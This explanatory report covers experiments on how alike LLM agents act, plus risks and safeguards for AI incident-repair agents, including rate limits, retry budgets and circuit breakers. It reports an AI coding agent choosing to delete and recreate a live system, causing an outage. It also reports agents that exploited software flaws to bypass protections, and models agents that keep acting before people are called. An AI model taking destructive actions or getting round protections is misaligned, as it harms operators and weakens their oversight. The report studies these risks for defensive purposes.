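In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini and could see their own recent travel times. Only the daily message they received differed between conditions.

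| Daily message | Agents choosing the road that was quieter the day before | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96% | 96 minutes |
| travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 minutes |
| name of the quieter road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| name of the quieter road, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 4% | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents left the crowded road each day and crowded the other one. With the warning, they stayed where they were because they expected a crowd on the other road, but it never formed. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the busy road took 95 minutes and would have taken 26 by switching alone. None of the ten groups that received the warning had broken this pattern after 100 rounds.

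A single sentence in the prompt moved agents on the same model from a nearly even split to near unanimity, so an operator who measures how alike agents act under one prompt cannot assume that the figure holds under another. The effect varied between models. Agents on Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less willing to take the recommended road, but they did not all choose the same road. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini agents did not consistently do so either. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split with or without the warning.

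Warning only some agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, where unwarned agents received both roads' travel times, warning five cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. The warned agents avoided the road that the others preferred, so the two tendencies partly cancelled out.

### Language models at the El Farol bar

Mori and Johnson tested a small version of the El Farol problem. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided whether to request a resource that could serve one or two of them. They could see recent attendance but could not communicate. With four agents and room for two, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller models, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, they would have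 overloaded it in about 31% of rounds.

More capable models therefore did worse, but their capability may not be the reason. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the 43 runs also differed in the personalities the prompts assigned and in how the agents randomised.

A high overload rate does not prove that agents' choices are correlated. Four independent agents that each went 74% of the time would overload the resource as often as the large models did. With three agents and room for one, the overload rate ranged from 25% when the prompts described the agents as cautious to 89% when they described them as optimistic. Yet within each group, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, and the optimistic agents overloaded the resource because each went too often.

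This kind of similarity raises the average number of agents that act, whereas correlation widens the spread around that average. The higher average is easier to detect, because too many requests appear in nearly every round of a short test, while a rare joint surge may not appear in one. An operator can correct the higher average by lowering each agent's chance of acting.

Mixing models does not always help. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), using a mixture of models increased overloads when the resource was scarce, and so did letting agents learn from experience. Whether more sophisticated agents helped or harmed depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. The agents knew neither figure, which makes the task harder than Arthur's original bar problem, where everyone knows the size of the bar.

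### Herding on other agents' choices

In the server, road and bar experiments, the agents decided at the same time. When agents act in sequence and see earlier choices, an early accident can influence every later agent. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from parallel online markets. Some markets showed how often others had downloaded each song.

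The new version used 13 models, with 17 separate worlds for each. In one world, 1,440 agents made their choices without any information about the others. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, which the researchers call weak influence. In another eight worlds of 720, the strong influence condition, the list also put the most recommended songs first. Across all models, there were 168,480 agents. Each one picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked, and the counts changed before the next agent's turn.

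To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of the recommendations with its share in the world without counts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up over all songs

share with counts × log(share with counts ÷ share without counts)

The result is zero if the two sets of shares match. Suppose there are only two songs and independent agents split evenly between them. The divergence is 0.02 if visible counts shift the split to 60–40, and 0.19 if they shift it to 80–20. Tripling the shift raises the divergence more than ninefold.

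In the main result, the divergence averaged over the models was about nine times that of the human participants under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. This does not mean that nine times as many agents followed the crowd.

Models that reason at length before answering herded less. The others diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also tended to diverge less, especially under strong influence. In that condition, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times the human figure.

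Even capable models did not reliably recover from a bad start. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half's ranking was closer to the independent one. The later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds among people, but results among the models were mixed, and their average change under strong influence was near zero. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the independent ranking did.

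The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to music and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and always tried four. The task also had no correct answer and no reward for finding one. The comparison between agents that saw counts and agents that didn't is much more reliable, since both groups had the same songs and instructions.

### Traders that ignored the crowd

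*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found much less herding. Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with AI traders run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The traders dealt in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, saw the price and the earlier trades, and could buy, sell or do nothing. Herding meant following the majority of earlier trades regardless of the private signal.

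In one version, the best choice was always to follow the private signal. The agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price reacted slowly to trades, so after a run of purchases, buying could be profitable even with a bad signal. The agents followed their signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals, and never herded, although herding would have been the better choice in over a third of cases.

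The agents' written reasoning helps to explain this. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, they valued the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. They ignored the evidence in the earlier trades, so their independence was partly a mistake.

A general instruction to maximise profit changed the agents' behaviour little. Agents whose prompts described them as professional traders trained to make money for their firm behaved much like the others, and raising the pay to a million pounds per unit of profit made no real difference. But when the prompts stated in which situations herding was most profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their expected profit nearly quadrupled. In a later presentation of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that the share of decisions following the private signal fell from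 97% to 19%.

In one variation, the researchers relabelled the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's decisions hardly changed. In a monoculture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, a dashboard with unusual colours could mislead every agent at once, even if none could see the others.

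### Why the results differ

An agent has more reason to follow others when it has little evidence of its own. The traders had strong evidence, a signal with a stated accuracy. The song agents had to choose among 48 unfamiliar titles before reading any lyrics, so the counts were among the few things that distinguished the songs.

Each trader's signal was also drawn separately, so agents that followed their signals often made different choices. In operations, a hundred agents may receive the same alert. If they all trust it and ignore one another, they will all act together, even though none of them is herding in Hansen and Lee's sense. Their result, though reassuring about agents that copy each other, is therefore much less so about agents that share a signal.

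Whether similarity does harm depends on the task. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that in about 53,000 games between copies of the same model, the copies did well when the best outcome required the same action from everyone. When it required different actions, they tended to duplicate each other, because they all had the same information and none of it indicated which copy should do what.

Incentives also differed. The server agents were told to finish their own jobs, and the El Farol agents scored points for their own success. Neither group was told to keep the whole system within its capacity, so these results may not apply to agents with that instruction. But even with it, nine identical agents would still need a way to decide which two should use server B.

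More capable models herded less on songs but shared more errors on quizzes. Both findings can be true, because a capable agent may give less weight to what others chose and still reach the same wrong answer on its own.

### How much carries over to incident repair

An operations agent can investigate before it acts. It can often query a server directly and discard a stale report, whereas the server agents could learn whether A had recovered only by risking a job on it. An operations agent also takes many steps, and small random differences early on may lead two copies to read different logs and reach different conclusions. It can also choose among many repairs, while most of these experiments offered two or three actions.

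Agents are more likely to agree when they share an alert, a runbook and a model, and when the obvious repair is the same for all of them, as it often is. Their diagnostic errors also have patterns. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) found that agents repeatedly failed to gather the decisive evidence, misread it, or overrode it with unsupported reasoning. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), agents sometimes blamed application services for errors in a database that those services shared. If ten agents made that mistake about the slow database in the earlier example, they would restart ten healthy servers, as the scripts did.

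Neither finding shows how often copies of an agent make the same error during the same incident. An operator could estimate this by replaying a recorded incident to 100 copies in a test environment and counting the repairs they order. The operator would need to repeat the test for many incidents, because a single incident does not show how much the number of copies that act varies between alerts. The test would also have to be large, since a correlation of only 0.01 was enough to overload the control plane in the earlier example of 1,000 agents.

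## How one alert could set off many harmful AI repairs

A wrong diagnosis does little damage if the agent can only write it down. Whether a mistake shared by many agents can cause an outage depends on what they are allowed to do without human approval.

### What operators let agents do

As of late 2026, agents investigate alerts at several large technology companies, but in most published accounts a person still approves any important change. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how Google uses agents in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running. It defines five levels of autonomy, from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where an agent manages a whole incident.

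Google's agent, AI Operator, is the first to respond to alerts. It investigates, settles on a likely cause and picks a repair. An engineer has to approve the repair for critical operations (level 2), but the agent carries out repairs for minor incidents alone (level 3). It hands over to a person if it can't find the cause or if the situation falls outside its permitted limits. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run in thousands of incidents, but they give no success rate. Malesevic and Heiser, in a shorter article also titled *AI in SRE*, add that Google sees no need to replace ordinary automation that already works.

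*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system in use at a major cloud provider, in which separate agents classify an incident, plan a repair, carry it out and check the result. For well-understood faults, the system resolves over 90% of incidents without human help, in minutes rather than the hours people took. It makes an unnecessary repair in fewer than 5% of cases. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, reports that none of these repairs visibly affected customers.

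Those averages don't show whether the unnecessary repairs come one at a time or in bursts, which depends on how correlated the agents' mistakes are.

Elsewhere, agents mostly investigate. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, its AI model Claude responds first when the company's system for building and testing software fails. Claude's first analysis arrives a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Engineers usually make the repair themselves, often by approving a code change that Claude wrote, though one engineer also runs a separate agent that turns new features up or down automatically. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the actions taken by an AWS team's agent only read data. The startup NeuBird goes further and puts its agent in charge of the whole response, subject to customers' approvals, according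 to *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), an article from sponsor-funded coverage.

After its November outage, Microsoft plans to deploy more agents to help engineers read diagnostic data faster. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats while this data was scattered across several tracking systems. The company wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. The reported plan covers diagnosis, not repair. But an hour leaves little time for approvals, since the engineers in November needed about three hours just to rule out a surge in traffic. Microsoft may eventually be tempted to let the agents make repairs as well.

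Letting agents act alone only on minor incidents is a reasonable precaution, but 400 slow services at once are not a minor incident, even if each one would be minor on its own and a restart might fix it.

### An invented incident

In this invented example, a company runs 400 services that share one database. Each service receives 250 requests a second. A cache in the service's memory answers 80% of them, so each service sends the database 50 queries a second. In total, the database receives 20,000 queries a second and can normally answer 30,000. Each service has its own AI operations agent, which is allowed to restart it without asking.

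A backup job starts and cuts the database's capacity to 19,000 queries a second for three minutes. The queue grows by 1,000 queries every second. After 38 seconds a new query waits two seconds, the alert threshold in every service.

If nobody did anything, the longest wait would be nine seconds. Queries from the services time out only after ten seconds, so no request would fail, and the queue would clear 18 seconds after the backup ended.

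Instead, the 400 agents investigate for two minutes. Each finds that its service is slow and full of waiting requests, that nobody has changed the code lately, and that the runbook recommends a restart.

| Time (min:sec) | Event | Queries per second sent | Queries per second the database can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | backup starts | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| 0:38 | all 400 services raise alerts | 20,000 | 19,000 |
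| 2:38 | agents restart all 400 services, which empties their caches | 100,000 | 19,000 |
| 3:00 | backup ends | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 7:38 | alerts are still active, so the agents investigate again | 100,000 | 30,000 |

With the caches empty, every request goes to the database. Wait times exceed ten seconds almost immediately, so the services time out before the answers arrive, and the caches stay empty. The backup ends 22 seconds after the restarts, but the overload continues as a metastable failure.

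A minority of the agents can cause this. Each restart adds 200 queries a second, and the database normally has 10,000 to spare. If 51 agents restarted their services and the other 349 correctly left theirs alone, the database would still be overloaded after the backup ended.

When the agents investigate a second time, the services are returning errors instead of just responding slowly. Some agents may add copies of their service, but the new copies also start with empty caches and don't reduce the load. By the time the agents page the engineers, the backup is long over and the logs are full of restarts. The engineers then have to work out that the restarts caused the overload and that another restart would not help.

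### How much of this has evidence

The evidence is strongest for the shared alert and the shared dependency, because both have contributed to real outages with conventional automation, including the one Cloudsoft described and Reddit's in 2016. A restart affects a database under load in the same way whether a script or an AI agent ordered it.

Repairs that alter the signals are also well documented in conventional systems, for example in AWS's load balancers in October 2025. For AI agents, the evidence is a description of how one agent, AI Operator, works. After a repair, it waits for a set period, then investigates again and tries something else if the alert is still active. That is sensible for an agent working alone, but in the invented incident each of the 400 agents would treat the active alert as a sign that its own repair had failed, even though the other 399 restarts had kept the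 alert active. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list amplified problems and cascading failures among the risks of using AI in operations, but report no case of either.

Evidence that agents diagnose too locally is mixed. In benchmark tests, agents sometimes blamed application services for errors in a database that those services shared. Malik concedes that incidents spanning, for example, the network and the computing servers need coordination between separate autonomous systems, which is still in development. But Anthropic's agent uses sub-agents to investigate each dependency, and an agent that did this in the invented incident would probably find the backup job. It is doubtful that all 400 agents would look only at their own service, but 51 doing so would be enough to cause the overload.

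The claim that many agents would choose the same repair is inferred from quizzes, games and herding experiments, because no published test has measured it in incident repair. A shared incident log could also lead agents to the same repair. At Anthropic, Claude keeps a log of past incidents with their causes and fixes, and reads it at the start of every new investigation. If the 400 agents shared such a log, and a restart had fixed the last slow service, they would all start from the same guess. Malik's system requires several runs of a model to agree on critical decisions, which should catch random errors but not an error the model makes every time.

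People arrive late because an agent that is allowed to act alone calls someone only after it gives up. Nobody has measured how much harder this makes an incident. In November, Microsoft's engineers struggled to maintain a shared understanding of the outage even though, according to the company, AI agents had nothing to do with it.

Existing safeguards might also interrupt this sequence. Google's agents cannot carry out a repair directly. A separate program does that after checking for other actions in progress, and this check could stop many of the restarts.

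### When agents change the same resource

The 400 restarts interfere with one another only through the load on the database. Agents can also conflict directly by changing the same resource. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one virtual machine, a rented computer that runs as software on a larger one. Agent A plans to delete the machine permanently, while Agent B plans to delete it and build a replacement.

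If B deletes the machine first, A's request fails because there is nothing left to delete. A keeps retrying and deletes the replacement as soon as B has built it. If A deletes the machine first, B's deletion fails, but B sees that the machine is gone and builds a new one. The outcome depends on timing, and the cloud provider's first error message doesn't indicate that another agent is working toward the opposite goal.

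Li and colleagues are developing CloudWeaver, software that intercepts agents' requests to the provider. It keeps a map of all resources, the dependencies between them and the operations in progress. Each agent receives only the part of the map relevant to its task.

CloudWeaver locks whatever a request would change before forwarding it. While one agent is creating a machine in a network, another agent can create a second machine there but cannot delete the network. CloudWeaver also reserves limited capacity. If only two machines can share a disk and one already uses it, two agents cannot both claim the remaining place.

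When requests conflict, CloudWeaver rejects one or makes it wait, and reports the blocking operation and its purpose. Agent A could then learn that Agent B intends to rebuild the machine, but someone would still have to decide whether the machine should exist.

Li and colleagues tested CloudWeaver on Microsoft's Azure cloud with six operations from three sessions. Two of the operations added different subnets, or sections, to the same virtual network, and Azure does not accept two such changes at once.

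| Method | Time | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| one operation at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| every ready operation at once | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

CloudWeaver ran the two conflicting operations one after the other and unrelated ones in parallel, which took 22.6% less time than running everything in sequence. The researchers also proved that the locking rules cannot leave agents waiting for one another forever. But the test was very small, with only six operations, and its workload came from a prepared trace, so the result doesn't show how AI agents would react to a conflict report.

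Locks would not have prevented the invented incident either, because each agent restarts a different service and no two requests touch the same resource. CloudWeaver would need a rule that counts each restart as using 200 of the database's 10,000 spare queries a second, which would let it allow 50 restarts at a time. The limits Li and colleagues describe are quotas, such as processor cores and network addresses, which are much easier to count than the load a restart will cause.

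### Whether agents should respond first

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies have designed on-call work around a shortage of human attention, setting alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers. Agents' attention is plentiful, so Tane would have them examine far more signals, fix what they can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. He is building a company on this idea.

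Tane thinks an investigation should end in a code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, and he advises teams to start with one noisy alert and an agent that can only read data. But his design lets automation make some fixes directly. He would also run thousands of checks where teams now run fifty, so one slow database could set off many more alerts than it does today, some of them over slight changes.

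The best argument for agents is that they can read context that a fixed script ignores. At Reddit in 2016, for example, an agent that read the engineers' migration plan could have learned why servers were missing from the old directory. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at a quiet hour but dangerous at a regional peak. Somarouthu explains that a drop in availability may come from a capacity problem, a fraud attack, a bad software release or a badly tuned alarm, and that checking each possibility requires different logs. In one case, in the middle of the night, his team's agent ruled out the competing explanations for stalled responses in under 14 minutes.

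In one of Anthropic's examples, 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning and found that it was safe to switch off. A script that reran missing tests would not have helped.

Gathering context takes time, though. In the invented incident, the agents investigated for two minutes, so they restarted the services just before the database would have recovered on its own.

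In a reply to Tane the next day, Hochstein said he expects some teams to adopt the idea, and worries that agents whose repairs make an incident worse will keep trying before any person gets involved. The engineers then have to deal with the effects of the failed repairs as well as the original fault, which was already too complex for the agents. They may also have to fight agents that are still acting.

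He doubts that better models will remove this risk, because he expects their behaviour to become harder to predict. He cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents in which agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to bypass protections and finish their work. He argues that a colleague who did that would seem unreasonable, and that engineers rely on being able to predict what colleagues will do.

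Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond it. Google's AI Operator calls a person when it cannot find a cause, and Malik's system does so when its estimated confidence is low. Neither rule would have helped with the 400 services, because every agent had a plausible cause and a familiar repair. The warning sign was that 399 other services had raised the same alert, which an agent could see only by looking beyond its own service. Tane's plan is much safer if agents must check for the same alert elsewhere before they act. Hochstein's concern would still apply to faults that give no such sign.

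### The Amazon incident

The clearest public case of an AI agent causing an outage through a drastic change involves a single agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of a Financial Times report, AWS engineers let its coding agent Kiro change a live system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer, and nobody else had to approve the change. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper there had been at least two such outages, both small but "entirely foreseeable".

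Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, and only in one region. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company denies that a second event affected AWS. It has since started requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

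The two accounts of the December event are largely compatible. The Financial Times reported that the agent chose a destructive action, and Amazon says the permissions allowed it. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so tighter settings would probably have prevented the outage. But the permissions don't explain why the agent chose to delete the environment, and an engineer with the same access might have tried something milder first. Amazon told the newspaper it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

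One agent damaged one service, and the fault did not spread, so the incident is not evidence of a correlated response. It suggests only that an agent with broad permissions may choose a far more damaging repair than the problem requires.

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a cascade caused by many AI operations agents. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion piece by a Cisco executive, describes an invented scenario in which three agents bring down a database within two minutes. One adds capacity, another removes what looks like excess capacity, and a third sends more traffic through the database. The article has a section headed "It's already happening", but the three real outages it includes, at AWS, Azure and Cloudflare, all involved conventional automation.

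The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring. Operators began letting agents make repairs alone only recently, and mostly for minor or well-understood faults. Companies also don't publish every incident. The one at Amazon became widely known because employees talked to a newspaper.

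## Rate limits, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Engineers limited how often conventional automation could act long before anyone let AI agents make repairs. A rate limit caps the number of requests or actions in a given time. A circuit breaker stops them once failures pass a threshold, and later tests whether to resume. Both work in much the same way whether a script or an agent chose the action. But each program in a fleet usually enforces its own limit based only on what it has observed, so the fleet as a whole can overload something even when every program stays within its limit.

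### The token bucket

A common way to limit a rate is the token bucket, which holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each action uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the program has to wait or give up. For example, a repair program might have a bucket of five tokens that gains one every ten minutes, with each restart using one token.

| Time (h:min) | Restarts requested | Tokens available | Restarts allowed | Tokens left |
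|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0:10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0:30 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0:40 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1:40 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

In any period of t minutes, the program can make at most 5 + t ÷ 10 restarts, which is 11 in an hour. The bucket's size limits bursts, and the refill rate limits the long-run average. A limit of 11 restarts per clock hour would be looser, because it would allow 11 at 1:59 and another 11 at 2:00.

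The software development kits that customers' programs use to call AWS limit retries with a token bucket that refills when requests succeed, rather than over time. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the bucket starts with 500 tokens. A retry uses 14 tokens after a temporary fault, such as a lost connection, and 5 after a throttling error, which a service returns when it is enforcing a rate limit. A successful retry returns the tokens it used, and a request that succeeds on the first attempt adds one. First attempts use no tokens, so an empty bucket never blocks new requests.

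Suppose a client sends ten requests a second, with the default of up to three attempts each, and the service goes down completely. Without the bucket, the client would send 30 attempts a second until the service came back. With it, the client uses up its 35 retries in about two seconds and then sends only the ten first attempts each second. After the service recovers, the bucket takes 49 seconds to refill. In May 2026 AWS announced that each retry would use 14 tokens, up from 5, so that clients would stop retrying sooner in a long outage. The new behaviour became the default on 10 November.

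AWS estimates that the bucket starts to drain when more than about 22% of requests hit temporary faults. This holds if each attempt fails independently of the last. If part of a database is unreachable, the same requests fail on every attempt, and each request uses 28 tokens. The bucket then drains when only 4% of requests fail.

### Backoff and jitter

A client that uses exponential backoff doubles its maximum wait after each failed attempt, and jitter makes the actual wait random. AWS's formula combines the two:

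wait = random number between 0 and 1 × min(20 seconds, base × 2ⁿ)

Here n is 0 for the first retry and 1 for the second. The base is one second after a throttling error and 0.05 seconds after a temporary fault.

Suppose 1,000 clients call a service at the same time. The service can answer 50 requests every tenth of a second and rejects the rest with a throttling error. Each client makes up to three attempts. Clients without jitter wait exactly one second before the second attempt and exactly two seconds before the third.

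| Attempt | Without jitter | With jitter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 at once, 50 answered | 1,000 at once, 50 answered |
| Second | 950 at once, 50 answered | 950 over one second, about 450 answered |
| Third | 900 at once, 50 answered | about 500 over three seconds, about 440 answered |
| Clients served in the end | 150 | about 940 |

Jitter spreads out retries that would otherwise arrive together and leave the service idle in between. The service still receives nearly the same number of requests, but it can answer most of them.

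But the random delay has to be long enough for the service to catch up. This service needs two seconds to answer 1,000 requests. If it returned a general server error when overloaded, the clients would use the shorter base delay and finish all three attempts within 150 milliseconds. The service could answer at most 100 requests in that time. An overloaded service should return a throttling error so that clients wait longer.

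Scheduled work needs jitter too. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes customers' servers that all sent their requests in the first few seconds of each minute. Once the customers spread the requests out, AWS could do the same work with fewer servers. For its own scheduled jobs, AWS delays each machine by a different amount, which stays the same from run to run. If the jobs then overload something, the overload follows a regular pattern that engineers can recognise.

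### Retry budgets

Jitter spreads retries out but doesn't limit how many there are. Google's *Handling Overload* describes two limits. The first allows each request up to three attempts, so the load can still grow to just under three times the original if a data centre is rejecting most of its requests. The second allows a client to retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests, which keeps the load to about 1.1 times the original.

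The second limit also reduces the multiplication across layers. With a 10% budget at each of three layers, the load grows by only a third (1.1³ = 1.33). Google goes further and lets only the layer directly above the overloaded one retry. Each request carries a count of its earlier attempts. If these counts show that many recent requests to an overloaded server were retries, other servers are probably overloaded too, so the server returns an error that tells the client not to retry.

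A simpler budget is a fixed number of retries, such as Google's example of 60 a minute per process. With that budget, a thousand processes could make 60,000 retries a minute. Envoy, the traffic-routing program, has an optional budget that defaults to 20% of active and waiting requests. According to Envoy's *Circuit breakers (proto)*, it also allows at least three retries at a time, however few requests there are. If a thousand copies of Envoy each had five active requests, they could run 3,000 retries at once, compared with 1,000 under the 20% limit alone.

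### Google's throttling formula

A fixed rate limit that protects a service when all its servers are running can be too high once some of them crash. In Google's example, a service works well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000, so a limit of 10,000 normally protects it. But if crashes leave only 10% of the servers healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second, far below the limit, before the service can recover.

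The server could reject the excess, but rejecting a request also takes work, and for a simple lookup it takes almost as much as answering. Google therefore has each client drop some of its own requests before they reach the network. The formula, which also appears in Apache Beam's *Source code for apache_beam.io.components.adaptive_throttler*, is

chance of dropping a request = max(0, (requests − K × accepts) ÷ (requests + 1))

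Requests is the number the application tried to make in the past two minutes, including those the client dropped. Accepts is the number the server accepted. K is a multiplier, usually 2, that sets how many rejections can occur before the client starts to drop requests. The 1 keeps the chance of dropping a request below 100%, so a few requests still reach the server when it accepts nothing.

Suppose an application tries to make 1,000 requests in two minutes, the server can accept 200, and K is 2. The client drops each request with a probability of (1,000 − 400) ÷ 1,001, or about 60%, so it sends roughly 400, and the server rejects half of them. While throttling, the client sends about K × accepts, so the limit rises and falls with the server's capacity. With K at 1.1, the client would send only 220 and the server would waste less effort on rejections. Google generally prefers 2 because the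 extra requests let clients detect a change in the server sooner.

The formula depends on a steady stream of requests. If a client's only request in the past two minutes was rejected, the client has only a 50% chance of dropping the next one. A hundred thousand such clients would still send about half their requests to a server that was accepting none. Google acknowledges that the method may not suit clients that send requests only occasionally.

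### A shared action budget

If each of 500 agents is allowed to restart its service twice an hour, together they can make 1,000 restarts, possibly all in the same minute, without any agent exceeding its limit. AWS's retry bucket has the same weakness because programs on different machines don't share it. A thousand clients could make 35,000 retries before their buckets ran out.

Operators sometimes deliberately set quotas that add up to more than a service's capacity. In an example from Google, a service has 10,000 processors, but its four largest customers have quotas that add up to 13,000. This assumes that the customers won't all reach their limits at once, which is reasonable if their peaks are independent, but a shared alert can make those peaks coincide.

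Dividing a safe total among the agents doesn't work well either. If a database can tolerate 20 restarts an hour, each of the 500 agents would get one restart every 25 hours. An agent with a troublesome service would soon run out, while most of the others would never use theirs.

In a shared action budget, all the agents take tokens from one bucket. In the invented incident, a backup slows a database and 400 agents restart their services. If the whole fleet had been limited to five restarts every five minutes, the load on the database would have risen from 20,000 queries a second to 21,000 instead of 100,000. The longest wait would have been 9.6 seconds, just under the ten-second timeout, and the queue would have cleared about 22 seconds after the backup ended.

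The other 395 agents would have to recheck their alerts before making another request. If the budget queued their requests instead, those requests would keep restarting healthy services for more than six hours.

The budget is also a new dependency that every agent shares. If the agents cannot reach it, they must either act without a limit or stop making repairs. A network fault could cut them off from the budget and set off their alerts at the same time. Allowing each agent one emergency restart is a compromise, but it still permits 500 restarts if there are 500 agents.

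A shared budget also slows recovery when many services do need the same repair at once. If a faulty configuration file has crashed all 400 services, restoring the old file at five repairs every five minutes would take over six and a half hours. Google's design principles for recovery, published on google.github.io, recommend building recovery tools to work as fast as possible and using policy to limit their speed. An engineer who has confirmed the cause can then raise the limit without rewriting the tool.

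Operators could also reserve part of the budget for urgent repairs. Google sorts requests into four levels of importance, and when a customer exceeds its quota, a server rejects requests at one level only if it is already rejecting all requests at lower levels. With the same rule for repairs, undoing a harmful change would not have to compete with routine restarts.

A limit on how fast automation can remove servers often needs a minimum capacity as well, because a slow mistake can still eventually remove every server. In 2017, an incorrect input to a maintenance tool removed too much capacity from AWS's S3 storage service. AWS then slowed the tool and blocked any removal that would take part of the system below its minimum capacity. Release It!'s *Governor* uses that name for a mechanism that slows automation, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running dangerously fast. According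 to a copy of the text on DevPath, Reddit built one into its autoscaler.

Emergency limits can also stay in force too long. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes rules that engineers had added to stop abusive traffic during past incidents and never removed. The rules later blocked ordinary visitors who had made only a handful of requests. They affected only three or four requests in every 100,000, which helps explain why GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media. Several layers of its systems can block a request, so engineers had to compare logs from each to find the rules responsible. GitHub now plans to treat emergency limits as temporary unless someone documents a decision to keep them.

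### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker has three states. While it is closed, calls go through and the breaker counts failures. If too many fail, it opens, and further calls return an error immediately without reaching the service. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets through a test call. If the test succeeds, the breaker closes. If not, it opens again.

Suppose a thousand clients each have a circuit breaker that opens when at least 10 of the last 20 calls have failed. If the service fails 30% of calls at random, about 5% of clients will have at least 10 failures in their first 20 calls, and their breakers will open even though the service's failure rate is below the 50% threshold. After ten batches of 20 calls, about two in five clients will have had at least one such batch. If the service fails 60% of calls, about 13% of clients will have fewer than 10 failures in a given batch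 and keep calling.

Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated a breaker that stops retries but still allows first attempts. With 100 clients, the breakers started to open at about half the intended failure rate. He then divided the same traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With more clients, the breakers opened too early and the results approached those of never retrying. Token buckets had the opposite problem. Each client with little traffic started with a full bucket and hardly used it, so the clients retried almost without limit. Sharing information between clients would change these results, but the clients would have to find and contact one another.

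Breakers can also turn a partial outage into a complete one. If a database is split into ten parts and one part fails, 10% of calls fail. A breaker set to open at a 5% failure rate would block the other 90% as well.

If many breakers open together, they may also close together. After 30 seconds, all the clients test the service, find that it works and send their full traffic again, which may overload it a second time. The overload in Cloudsoft's case kept coming back in much the same way. Waiting a random time before each test and increasing traffic gradually both help to prevent this.

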